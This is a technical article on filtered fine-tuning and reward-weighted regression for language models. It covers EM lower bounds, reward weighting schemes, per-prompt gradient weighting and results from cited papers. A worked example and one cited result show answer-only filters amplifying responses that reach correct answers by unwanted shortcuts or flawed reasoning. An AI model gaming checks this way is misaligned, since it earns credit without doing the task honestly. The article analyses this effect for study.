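# Reward-Weighted Regression and the Failures of Filtered Fine-Tuning

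## What filtered fine-tuning is and the ideas needed to analyse it

Filtered fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model with its own output. A developer samples answers from the model, tests each one, discards those that fail, and trains the model to imitate the rest. The training step is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind used on human-written examples. Most papers call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) groups it with several related methods under the name "success conditioning" and summarizes their common idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed".

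Reward-weighted regression (RWR) is older than filtered fine-tuning. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that earn a numerical reward, and was first applied to robot control. Like filtered fine-tuning, it samples behaviour and fits a model to the samples by supervised learning, but it weights each sample by its reward or by some non-negative function of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, weighting by reward is the same as filtering, so theoretical results about RWR also apply to filtered fine-tuning. However, papers use the name for different weightings. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes RWR as weighting by the exponential of the reward, which gives a failed answer a weight of 1 and a successful one 2.72. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*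 (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) uses the name for weighting by the reward itself, and only this version reduces to a filter.

### The procedure

One round goes like this:

1. Draw a set of prompts x, such as maths problems, coding tasks or user requests.
2. Sample several responses y to each prompt from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score every response. A program may compare the final answer with a known one or run unit tests, or a second model may grade the response.
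4. Keep the responses that pass (R = 1) and discard the others (R = 0).
5. Fine-tune on the kept pairs of prompt and response.
6. If another round seems worthwhile, go back to the first step with the new model as the sampler.

The steps leave many details unspecified. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed the method as "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each training question. They rejected any solution with a wrong final answer or arithmetic that failed a check in Python, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, of which only about five were distinct. They added those to the original human-written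 solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained LLaMA on the mixture, which raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model produced almost 89 correct solutions per question, but fewer than three were distinct, and its accuracy did not improve.

Deduplication affects both the theory and the results because it gives common and rare solutions equal weight in the training set. Without it, a solution that the model produces forty times appears forty times, so the kept data follow the model's own frequencies. The mathematics of filtered fine-tuning is simplest in this case.

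### Variants and present use

The loop has gone by several names since 2022, and the differences between them are mostly differences in a single step.

- STaR: Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, drew one written rationale per question and kept it if it led to the right answer; where the model failed, they showed it the answer as a hint and asked for a rationale again.
- RAFT: Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, sampled K responses per prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the current model on it and repeated.
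- RFT: Yuan and colleagues ran a single round on maths problems, with many samples per question.
- ReST, also from 2023, uses a graded reward and fine-tunes several times on one batch of samples, with a higher cutoff each time.
- ReST-EM: Singh and colleagues simplified ReST to a yes-or-no reward, left human-written answers out of the training set, and restarted from the base model in every round.

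RAFT filters responses relative to each other. It keeps the best of K responses even if all K are bad, and discards a good response if another of the K is slightly better. The other four methods use a fixed standard, at least within one pass of training.

Mathematics was the first big application of filtered fine-tuning, and code followed soon after. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 programming problems. RAFT was a method for preference tuning, which means adjusting a model towards responses that people like, and Dong and colleagues tested it on a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. More recently, filtered fine-tuning has spread to agents, which are models that take many steps and call outside tools. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard paradigm for agents.

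*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on tool-using agents that write weather reports, counts a run as eligible only if the answer earns full credit, the server has logged a call to the tool the question requires, no infrastructure has failed and the output has the right form. The 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool call on 31.7% of its runs, and the 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0%. At most two eligible runs per question then go into the training set. A second filter chooses them by fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses, so it selects partly for brevity.

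Large developers use filtered fine-tuning as one stage among several. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that its developers used rejection sampling to build supervised data for logical reasoning, and used it again with reinforcement learning to improve their coding and agent data. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the developers' own report on a vision-language model for robots, filtered fine-tuning sits between two stages of reinforcement learning. The team first trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, then sampled four reasoning traces per query from it. They kept a trace only if its answer scored above a threshold and a critic model rated its reasoning as coherent and grounded in the image. They also favoured queries on which the surviving traces agreed with each other. About a million examples remained. The team fine-tuned the earlier pre-trained checkpoint on them, because the reinforcement-learned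 model's range of outputs had become narrow, and stopped after one iteration.

In that pipeline, the model that generates the data is already distinct from the model that learns from it. In *Marathoner* (2026), the two come from different model families. *Marathoner* trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the 40,820 successful agent runs produced by Kimi K3. Most of the theory concerns a model that learns from its own samples, or from those of a recent copy. The filter works the same way with an outside teacher, but it selects from the teacher's behaviour, so it gives little indication of how much the student's behaviour must change.

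### Policies, pass rates and an example with four answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the model's policy. π_0 denotes the starting model, π_k the model after k rounds, and π_θ a model during training, with adjustable parameters θ.

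The pass rate p of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response gets through the filter. Expected reward is the average reward over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives to them:

J(π) = E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ R(x, y) ]

With a yes-or-no filter, expected reward is the pass rate averaged over prompts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples passes, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a single prompt with pass rate p. At a pass rate of 0.40, four samples contain at least one success about 87% of the time.

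Now take one prompt, say a maths problem with a numerical answer, and sort everything the model might write into four kinds.

| Response | Description | Filter | Starting model π_0 | After one exact round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, common method | accepts | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| B | correct, rare method | accepts | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | right answer by an unwanted shortcut | accepts | 0.04 | 0.10 |
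| D | wrong answer | rejects | 0.60 | 0 |

The pass rate is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.40. The last column is the target distribution q, which is the starting policy conditioned on acceptance:

q(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · R(x, y) / p

The share of each accepted kind is divided by 0.40, so each, including the shortcut, grows by a factor of 2.5. Answers of kind C occur in practice. When Singh and colleagues tried STaR's method of giving the model the correct answer as a hint, the model produced substantially more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. A filter that checks only the answer accepts all of these.

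"Exact" means that the developer has unlimited samples and the fine-tuned model reproduces q perfectly. Neither is true in practice, so the table shows the procedure's target, which a real run only approximates. Ten samples from π_0 contain, on average, three responses of kind A, and more often than not they contain no B. A perfect score on one training prompt is also weak evidence of performance on new ones. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran a single round on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, drawing 192 samples for each of 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty and training on the 7,961 distinct correct samples out of 19,200. On fresh problems, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 69.6% when the model always chose its most probable next token. Accuracy under random sampling rose more, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% depending on the set of prompts, but Chaudhry could not separate that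 gain from the effect of the model learning to state its answer in the expected format.

### Likelihood, divergence and policy gradients

Fine-tuning on the kept responses means minimizing their negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = − average over kept (x, y) of Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to each token of a kept response, given the tokens before it. Wrong answers become rarer only because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of kept responses leaves less for everything else. No term in the loss directly lowers the probability of D. The reward doesn't appear in the loss either, and affects training only by determining which examples the filter keeps.

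To say how far one distribution is from another, the theory mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_y a(y) log( a(y) / b(y) )

KL(a ‖ b) is zero when a and b are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the distributions matters because the average is over responses drawn from the first one. Suppose that a model answers the example prompt with A every time. Then KL(π_θ ‖ q) is log(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats, which is small because A is also likely under the target q. But KL(q ‖ π_θ) is infinite, because the target includes B and C and the model never produces them. Minimizing KL(q ‖ π_θ) therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the target (mode covering), while minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ q) lets it settle on a few good responses and leave out the rest (mode seeking).

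Log-likelihood training minimizes the covering KL divergence, KL(q ‖ π_θ), because the average negative log-likelihood on samples from q equals this divergence plus a constant that does not depend on θ. Papers on filtered fine-tuning often include a different KL term that is easy to confuse with this one. Dong and colleagues offer an optional penalty on KL(π_θ ‖ π_0), which compares the trained model with the starting model and does not involve q. They chose this order because it heavily penalizes responses that the starting model would almost never give.

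The main alternative to these methods is the policy gradient, which adjusts θ in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) starts from its simplest form, REINFORCE, in which the developer samples a response from the current model and moves θ along R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x). With a reward of 0 or 1, this is the supervised update on accepted responses and no update on rejected ones, which is why Zelikman and colleagues could present STaR as an approximate policy gradient. But REINFORCE requires fresh samples from the current model, whereas filtered fine-tuning takes many steps on a batch sampled from an earlier version. In Chaudhry's experiments, the ordinary filtered runs sampled once and the iterated version three times, while the policy-gradient runs drew new samples at each of 300 steps. Those runs used GRPO,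 a common form of policy gradient for language models, which also subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses in a group of ten pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8, so GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. If all ten pass or all ten fail, the group contributes nothing to the update.

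A policy gradient method derives its update from an objective, J. Filtered fine-tuning starts with the update, which is to copy whatever passed, without defining a quantity that copying is supposed to maximize. Any mixture of A, B and C would maximize expected reward on the example prompt, including one with no shortcuts, yet the exact round always produces 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. This leaves open what the procedure optimizes and which of its failures follow from that.

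## Why filtering and imitating is a step of expectation-maximization

Filtered fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound equals the pass rate for the model that produced the samples, so any model that scores higher on the bound than this one must also pass more often. Expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for fitting models when part of the data is missing, works by building bounds of this kind. One round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is one iteration of EM.

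### Success as the observation

EM needs something observed and something hidden. Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation, and suppose someone learns only that the model succeeded, without seeing what it wrote. Success is then the observation and the response is the hidden variable. If R(y) is the probability that response y succeeds, the model's overall probability of success is

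P(success) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y) = J(θ)

To get the model's probability of success, multiply the chance that it writes each possible response by the chance that the response succeeds, then add up the results. This sum is the expected reward, and with a yes-or-no filter it is the pass rate. Maximizing expected reward is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation with a single data point, "success". The developer assumes this success, whether or not one has happened, and looks for the parameters that make it most probable.

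Graded rewards can be interpreted the same way if they are non-negative and have a maximum, because dividing them by that maximum turns them into probabilities.

### The lower bound, line by line

The obstacle to maximizing J directly is the sum over all possible texts. EM gets around it with an auxiliary distribution q, which may be any distribution that gives some probability to every response with a positive reward and none to the rest. Then

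1. log J(θ) = log Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y)
2. log J(θ) = log Σ_y q(y) · [ π_θ(y) R(y) / q(y) ]
3. log J(θ) ≥ Σ_y q(y) log[ π_θ(y) R(y) / q(y) ] = F(q, θ)

Line 1 is the definition. Line 2 multiplies and divides each term by q(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from q. Line 3 uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. (For 1 and 4, the log of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logs is 0.69.) With the logarithm inside the average, the log of π_θ(y) R(y) / q(y) splits into a sum of separate terms, and only one of them involves the model.

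The loss in line 3 has an exact size. By Bayes' rule, the model's distribution over responses given success is π_θ(y | success) = π_θ(y) R(y) / J(θ). Putting this into F gives

F(q, θ) = log J(θ) − KL( q ‖ π_θ(· | success) )

So the gap is a KL divergence, which is zero only when q matches the model's distribution over successful responses. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same identity for whole sequences of actions and derives several later algorithms from it.

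### The E-step and the M-step

The E-step holds the model fixed at π_old and picks the q that closes the gap:

q(y) = π_old(y) R(y) / J(π_old)

This is the target distribution from the four-answer example. Nobody has to calculate it, because sampling from π_old and throwing away the failures produces draws from q.

The M-step holds q fixed and changes the model. Written out,

F(q, θ) = E_q[ log π_θ(y) ] + E_q[ log R(y) ] − E_q[ log q(y) ]

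and θ appears only in the first term. The M-step therefore maximizes the average log-probability that the model gives to responses from q. In terms of samples from the old model, that average is

E_q[ log π_θ(y) ] = E_{y∼π_old}[ R(y) log π_θ(y) ] / J(π_old)

Reward-weighted regression weights each sample's log-likelihood by its reward R. If R is always 1 or 0, the objective becomes the average log-likelihood of the accepted samples, which ordinary fine-tuning also maximizes.

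This explains why the exact round gives 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, even though any mixture of A, B and C would pass every time. With q fixed, F has only one maximizer, while expected reward has many. A model that always answers A has a perfect pass rate, but its F is minus infinity because its KL(q ‖ π_θ) is infinite. The accepted responses, including the shortcut, keep their old proportions because of the bound, since the pass rate doesn't require them to.

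### Why a round cannot lower the pass rate

Three facts make a chain:

log J(θ_new) ≥ F(q, θ_new) ≥ F(q, θ_old) = log J(θ_old)

The left inequality is Jensen's. The middle one holds because the M-step chose θ_new to make F as large as possible, and the old parameters were among the candidates. The equality on the right is the E-step, which closed the gap at the old model. Substituting the formula for q puts a number on the improvement:

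J(θ_new) ≥ J(θ_old) · e^Δ, where Δ = E_q[ log π_new(y) − log π_old(y) ]

Δ is the average gain in the log-probability of an accepted response, summed over its tokens. If Δ is 0.1 nats, a pass rate of 0.40 must rise to at least 0.44. The M-step need not reach its maximum, because any model that fits the accepted responses at least as well as the old one has Δ ≥ 0 and so passes at least as often.

One round, carried out exactly, raises the pass rate on this prompt to 1 if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same response. With a noisy filter, the pass rate stays below 1. Qin and Springenberg use a toy problem with two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If the starting policy picks them equally often, it succeeds 75% of the time, and a third of its successes come from the worse action. Imitating the successes therefore gives the worse action a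 probability of one third and raises the success rate to 83%. A coding task with flaky tests, or a model acting as grader, would behave the same way.

Graded rewards have their own proof. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, write the exact update in closed form and show that improvement follows from the fact that a variance is never negative. For a single response the calculation is short. The new policy is π_old(y) R(y) / J, so its expected reward is E[R²] / J, with the average taken under the old policy, and

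J_new = J + Var(R) / J

The expected reward rises unless every response the model might give earns the same reward. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), and the formula gives a new expected reward of p + (1 − p) = 1, as it should.

### A second route to the same objective

Qin and Springenberg reach the same training objective without a hidden variable. They start from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive number u. Expected reward under a new model can be an average over the old model's samples, if each sample carries a correction:

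J(θ) = E_{y∼π_old}[ u(y) R(y) ], where u(y) = π_θ(y) / π_old(y)

The ratio u is an importance weight. It exceeds 1 for responses that the new model gives more often than the old one. Replacing u by 1 + log u can only lower the right-hand side, since R is never negative, so

J(θ) ≥ E_{y∼π_old}[ R(y) (1 + log π_θ(y) − log π_old(y)) ] = J(π_old) · (1 + Δ)

The only part that depends on θ is again the reward-weighted log-likelihood, and Δ is the same quantity as before. The two derivations therefore lead to the same M-step but give different lower bounds. The bound from Jensen's inequality is always at least as tight, because e^Δ is never smaller than 1 + Δ. The table compares the two bounds on the four-answer example. The partly trained model in the table gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.44.

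| Model | Δ | Actual pass rate | Bound from Jensen | Bound from u ≥ 1 + log u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partly trained | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Exact target | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Always answers A | −∞ | 1.00 | 0 | −∞ |

Both bounds equal the true objective at the old policy and have the same slope there as expected reward. The first small step of fine-tuning on accepted samples is therefore a policy-gradient step. Further from the old policy, the bounds can diverge from the pass rate, which matters in long training runs.

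Papers often drop the terms that do not depend on θ, which can hide the bound's purpose. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound as J(θ) ≥ c · E[log π_θ], where the average is over successful demonstrations and c is the reference policy's probability of producing one. The log-probability of a text is at most zero, so the right-hand side is too, and the inequality holds for any model because a pass rate cannot be negative. The missing constant does not affect which θ is best, but it makes the bound equal the objective at the reference policy. Without that equality, we could not infer a higher pass rate from a higher bound.

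### From robot arms to language models

The EM interpretation predates language models. In 1989 Hinton proposed the relative payoff procedure, a reinforcement learning algorithm that wasn't based on following a gradient. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, mapped it onto a form of EM, which proved that it always increases the average return under certain conditions. This guarantee was attractive because it holds even when the procedure makes large changes to the parameters, while the usual justification for gradient methods covers only small steps.

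The name came ten years later from a robotics paper, Peters and Schaal's *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), on learning a robot arm's motor commands without a model of its mechanics. Their policy was a normal distribution around a linear function of the arm's state. For such a policy the M-step is weighted least squares, which a computer solves in one step, with each tried command weighted by its transformed reward. Their rewards were negative costs with no lower limit, so they could not be used as weights. Peters and Schaal instead used weights that fall exponentially with cost, and re-estimated the rate of decay in every round as one over the weighted average cost. As the arm improves, its costs shrink and the weights fall more steeply. On a one-dimensional test problem, this adaptive rate made convergence four times faster. A simulated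 arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours, with commands almost identical to the known optimum. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and tracked its path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

That work treated each command as a separate problem with an immediate reward. Kober and Peters, in *Policy Search for Motor Primitives in Robotics*, extended the bound to whole episodes, in which many actions share one return. This is closer to a language model, where many tokens share one verdict. They showed that following the slope of the bound at the sampling policy gives the ordinary policy gradient, while maximizing the bound outright gives EM updates with no learning rate to tune. (Their text describes the M-step as minimizing the KL divergence from the new policy to the reward-weighted old one. Their equation has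 the opposite order, and the equation is right: it is the covering direction.)

Their own algorithm, PoWER, keeps the bound but explores by perturbing the parameters of the movement instead of adding fresh noise to every action. On two simulated reaching tasks, PoWER did best of five methods and the episodic version of RWR did worst. Since both algorithms are built on the same bound, this suggests that what the sampler tries can matter more than the update that follows.

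Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, then added an explicit limit on each update, maximizing expected reward while capping the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the observed data. The solution multiplies the old policy by an exponential weight, exp(δ/η), where δ is roughly how much better than expected an action turned out. The temperature η follows from the chosen limit, and a tighter limit makes the weights more even. One of their tests, simulated table tennis, used a binary reward of 1 for a successful hit and 0 for a miss. From an initial success rate of about 24%, the method could stall at about 39%. Better starting policies reached up to 59%.

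Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO; Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2018) has the same exponential E-step and, as Furuta and colleagues describe it, a second KL limit on the M-step, which keeps the fitted network close to the old one even if moving further would fit the weighted data better. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), Peng, Kumar and colleagues aimed for simplicity instead. They fixed the temperature, reused data from earlier policies, capped very large weights, and subtracted a baseline from each return before exponentiating. The baseline estimates the average return from that state, and Peng and colleagues credit it with a large part of their improvement over RWR. On a single prompt it would have no effect, because it scales every weight by the same factor, which normalization removes. It matters only when several states or prompts share one training set.

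When Furuta and colleagues swapped implementation details between algorithms in this family, performance often dropped sharply, and MPO depended on its activation function and on layer normalization. A ranking of complete algorithms is therefore weak evidence of which weighting is best.

Singh and colleagues applied the method to language models as ReST-EM. They treated sampling and filtering as the E-step and fine-tuning as the M-step, and returned to the simplest weights, 1 and 0. Qin and Springenberg interpreted the wider ReST family as repeatedly optimizing the fine-tuning bound. The M-step changed most, because Peters and Schaal could solve theirs exactly, whereas a language model is trained for some number of gradient steps from a chosen starting checkpoint.

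### Raw, exponentiated and yes-or-no weights

These methods use different weights, and the choice affects the result of a round even when the rewards rank the responses identically. For two answers that the model gives equally often, the table shows their shares after one exact round, first with rewards of 1 and 0, then with 10 added to both.

| Weight | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
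| The reward itself, R | 100 / 0 | 52 / 48 |
| exp(R) | 73 / 27 | 73 / 27 |
| exp(R / 0.2) | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 |
| 1 if R is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |

Raw weights depend on where the reward scale has its zero. In the right-hand column, where the rewards are 11 and 10, the better answer gets 11/21 of the weight, or 52%, even though the gap between the rewards is the same as before. The gain is Var(R) / J, and adding a positive constant to every reward raises J without changing the variance, so the gain shrinks. With these rewards, the better answer would need 49 exact rounds to reach a share of 99%.

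This is a problem for reward models trained on human comparisons. Adding 10 to all their scores changes no comparison, so the data don't determine where zero should be. RAFT avoids the problem by keeping the best of K responses, which depends only on their ranking.

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the exponential weights, exp(R/β), by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. Doubling every reward does change their relative sizes, with the same effect as halving the temperature β. Weights equal to the raw reward R keep their relative sizes when the rewards are doubled. Furuta and colleagues place both kinds of weights in one family, because weighting by R is the same as exponentiating log R.

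Exponential weights also never reach zero, so the model still imitates its failed answers. In the four-answer example with β = 1, an exact round would raise the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.64, while the filter would raise it to 1. A lower temperature brings the result closer to the filter's.

Exponentiating the reward also changes the EM guarantee, because the bound then applies to the average of exp(R/β) instead of the average of R. Peters and Schaal required their transformation to be positive and strictly monotonic, with a constant integral, so that the best policy would stay the same. Štrupl and colleagues show that these conditions are not enough. Suppose a noisy grader always gives one answer 0.6 and gives another 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.5. But with β = 1, its weight is 1.82 and the second answer's average weight is 1.86,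 so EM moves towards the second answer. If the grader is consistent and there is only one prompt, this problem does not arise, because the response with the highest reward also has the highest weight.

A yes-or-no weight needs neither a temperature nor a meaningful zero, but it needs a cutoff that changes with the reward scale. It also ignores all reward differences between responses on the same side of the cutoff. As a compromise for data with quality grades, Qin and Springenberg propose setting several cutoffs and including a response once for each cutoff it clears. This is raw weighting with the number of cutoffs cleared as the reward, and it runs on unmodified fine-tuning code.

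### What the guarantee assumes

The promise that a round cannot lower the pass rate rests on conditions that real training meets only in part.

Rewards must not be negative. With a negative weight, the objective improves without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, and neither bound holds. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this, as Štrupl and colleagues do in their proof, but the developer must know the lowest possible reward, and a large constant slows progress in the way just described.

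There must also be enough samples. Δ is an average over all the responses in q, while training improves the average over those that the developer happened to draw. The difference can be large. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so at a starting pass rate of 0.40 the true Δ cannot exceed log(1/0.40), or 0.92 nats per response. For a 500-token solution, that is less than 0.002 nats per token. If the training loss falls further than this, the model is learning the particular samples, and the extra gain in likelihood guarantees nothing about the pass rate. (Samples drawn at a reduced temperature are an exception, because the loss then also falls as the model learns the sharper distribution.)

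A round is exact only if the model is flexible enough to represent the target. Štrupl and colleagues assume a policy that can take any value in each state independently, which no neural network can do. Avoiding a decline requires less flexibility, because the old model is always one of the candidates, so the best candidate fits the accepted samples at least as well as the old model does. With many prompts, though, this guarantees only that the average doesn't decline, and a model of limited flexibility may improve on some prompts while getting worse on others.

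The developer must also train the new model for long enough. If training continues from the model that produced the samples, any real improvement in fit is sufficient. ReST-EM restarts from the base model in every round, so from the second round on, the new model starts with a worse fit than the sampler had. If training stops before the new model fits as well as the sampler did, the middle inequality in the chain fails and the pass rate may drop.

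Finally, the accepted samples must keep their natural frequencies. Deduplication, which Yuan and colleagues used, replaces q with a flatter distribution, so the bound no longer equals the pass rate at the old model. If the training set for the example prompt holds one copy each of A, B and C, a model that gives each of them a probability of 0.10 fits the set better than the starting model does, with an average log-likelihood of −2.30 against −2.41, but its pass rate is 0.30, down from 0.40.

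## How the training signal is divided among prompts

The EM argument applies to one prompt at a time, but a real training set mixes accepted responses to thousands of prompts, and how the developer combines them determines what the round improves. Suppose a model passes an easy prompt 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the developer samples ten responses to each. On average, eight responses to the easy prompt and one to the hard prompt pass. If the developer pools all nine with equal weight, the easy prompt supplies eight ninths of the training signal. If the developer averages the loss within each prompt first and then across prompts, each prompt supplies half. At the start of the round, pooling moves the model in the direction that raises the average pass rate fastest, while averaging within prompts moves it approximately in the direction that raises the average logarithm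 of the pass rate fastest.

### Two objectives from the same samples

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the logarithmic case in a few lines. Write p(x) for the current model's pass rate on prompt x. The gradient of any probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇p(x) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

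Dividing both sides by p(x) gives the gradient of log p(x) on the left. On the right, it turns an average over all samples into an average over the accepted ones:

∇ log p(x) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) | R(x, y) = 1 ]

Averaging the log-likelihood gradients of the accepted responses to a prompt x estimates ∇ log p(x), where p(x) is the model's pass rate on that prompt. If a developer pools the accepted responses from all prompts instead, each prompt adds one gradient per accepted response. With N samples per prompt, about N · p(x) are accepted, so the prompt contributes about N · p(x) · ∇ log p(x), which equals N · ∇p(x). Because N is the same for every prompt, the pooled sum points along the gradient of the average pass rate. Both results hold at the start of a round, while the model in training is still the one that produced the samples.

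The eight-to-one imbalance in the pooled file is right if the goal is to raise the average pass rate. A relative improvement of 1% adds 0.8 percentage points on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one, and the pooled counts weight relative improvements in the same ratio.

In EM terms, pooling corresponds to observing one success on a randomly chosen prompt. The prompt is then part of the hidden variable, and given a success, the easy prompt is eight times as likely as the hard one to have been chosen. Averaging within prompts corresponds to observing a success on every prompt, which has a log-likelihood of Σ_x log p(x). The guarantee from the single-prompt case extends to both procedures, so an exact pooled round cannot lower the average pass rate, and an exact per-prompt round cannot lower the average log pass rate.

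### What a limited number of samples estimates

Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE and GRPO both fit a family of objectives, E_x[ h(p(x)) ], where p(x) is the probability of a correct answer to prompt x and h is any increasing function. The gradient for one prompt is h′(p) ∇p, so the slope of h is the weight on that prompt. REINFORCE has h(p) = p and weights every prompt equally. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are 0 or 1. When groups are large, this weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

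Averaging the accepted responses among N samples, and skipping the prompt if there are none, gives

h_N(p) = log p + H_N + Σ_{r=N+1}^∞ (1 − p)^r / r

where H_N is the constant 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The last sum is the correction for finite sampling. It is negligible for easy prompts and large for hard ones, and it keeps the objective finite: as p approaches zero, log p falls without limit but h_N goes to zero. A developer who wants exactly the logarithm can instead keep sampling each prompt until a fixed number of responses have passed.

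Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same function by another route and give it a more useful form. The logarithm has the series log p = −Σ_k (1 − p)^k / k, and (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Cutting the series off after N terms leaves, up to a constant,

Σ_{k=1}^N pass@k / k

They prove that the per-prompt average over N samples is an unbiased estimate of this sum's gradient. At least one sample passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and in that case the expected average is ∇ log p. Otherwise the update is zero. Multiplying the two and writing ∇ log p as ∇p / p gives the weight on a prompt:

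w_N(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

With one sample the weight is 1, as in REINFORCE. With unlimited samples it is 1/p. In between, it can never exceed N, however hard the prompt. Drawing more samples in REINFORCE only reduces the noise, whereas here it also changes the objective. (The version that Tajwar and colleagues use in practice, MaxRL, subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, and its objective stops at N − 1.)

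| Method | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.99 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Per-prompt average, 10 samples | (1 − (1 − p)^10)/p | 1.01 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
| Average log pass rate | 1/p | 1.01 | 1.25 | 10 |

With ten samples, the hard prompt therefore gets about five times the weight of the easy one, compared with eight times under the true logarithm. GRPO gives the two nearly equal weight, and its weight rises again for prompts that the model solves almost every time.

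Davis and Recht doubt that the average log pass rate counts as maximum likelihood unless each prompt has a single correct answer. When a prompt has several, they compare the situation to a labelling task with more than one acceptable label. Tajwar and colleagues treat the final answer as the label and the reasoning before it as the hidden variable. This suits a maths problem with one numerical answer better than a coding task that many programs can solve.

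### Why pooled data favour easy prompts, and what developers do about it

Pooling matches the gradient of the average pass rate exactly only on the first step. Over the many steps that follow, the pooled loss understates how much can be gained from a hard prompt, which is one reason pooling is called biased. The bound from u ≥ 1 + log u shows this for the two prompts. Learning the easy prompt completely would raise its pass rate by 0.20 and the pooled objective by 0.18. Learning the hard prompt completely would raise its pass rate by 0.90 but the pooled objective by only 0.23.

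The imbalance in real datasets can be severe. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a subset of MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset built by sampling answers to the MATH competition problems and keeping the correct ones. Of the five difficulty levels assigned by human annotators, the hardest contained the most problems, yet 51.1% of those problems had no response in the synthetic set, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all responses. The effect is weaker on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough to yield correct samples. With graded rewards, a single cutoff for all prompts can skew the counts further.

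The simplest remedy is to cap the number of accepted responses per prompt. A cap of two, like the one in *Zephyrus-R1*, would reduce an eight-to-one imbalance between an easy and a hard prompt to two-to-one. Keeping one response per prompt, chosen at random, gives the same expected gradient as averaging within prompts, but with more noise. Averaging discards no responses, but it puts the hard prompt's entire weight on a single response, which the model may memorize.

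Tong and colleagues collected more responses to the hard prompts instead. They tried two schemes, both with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL as the sampler:

- Uniform: sample each problem until 40 responses are correct.
- Prop2Diff: make the number of correct responses proportional to the problem's failure rate, with 192 for the hardest.

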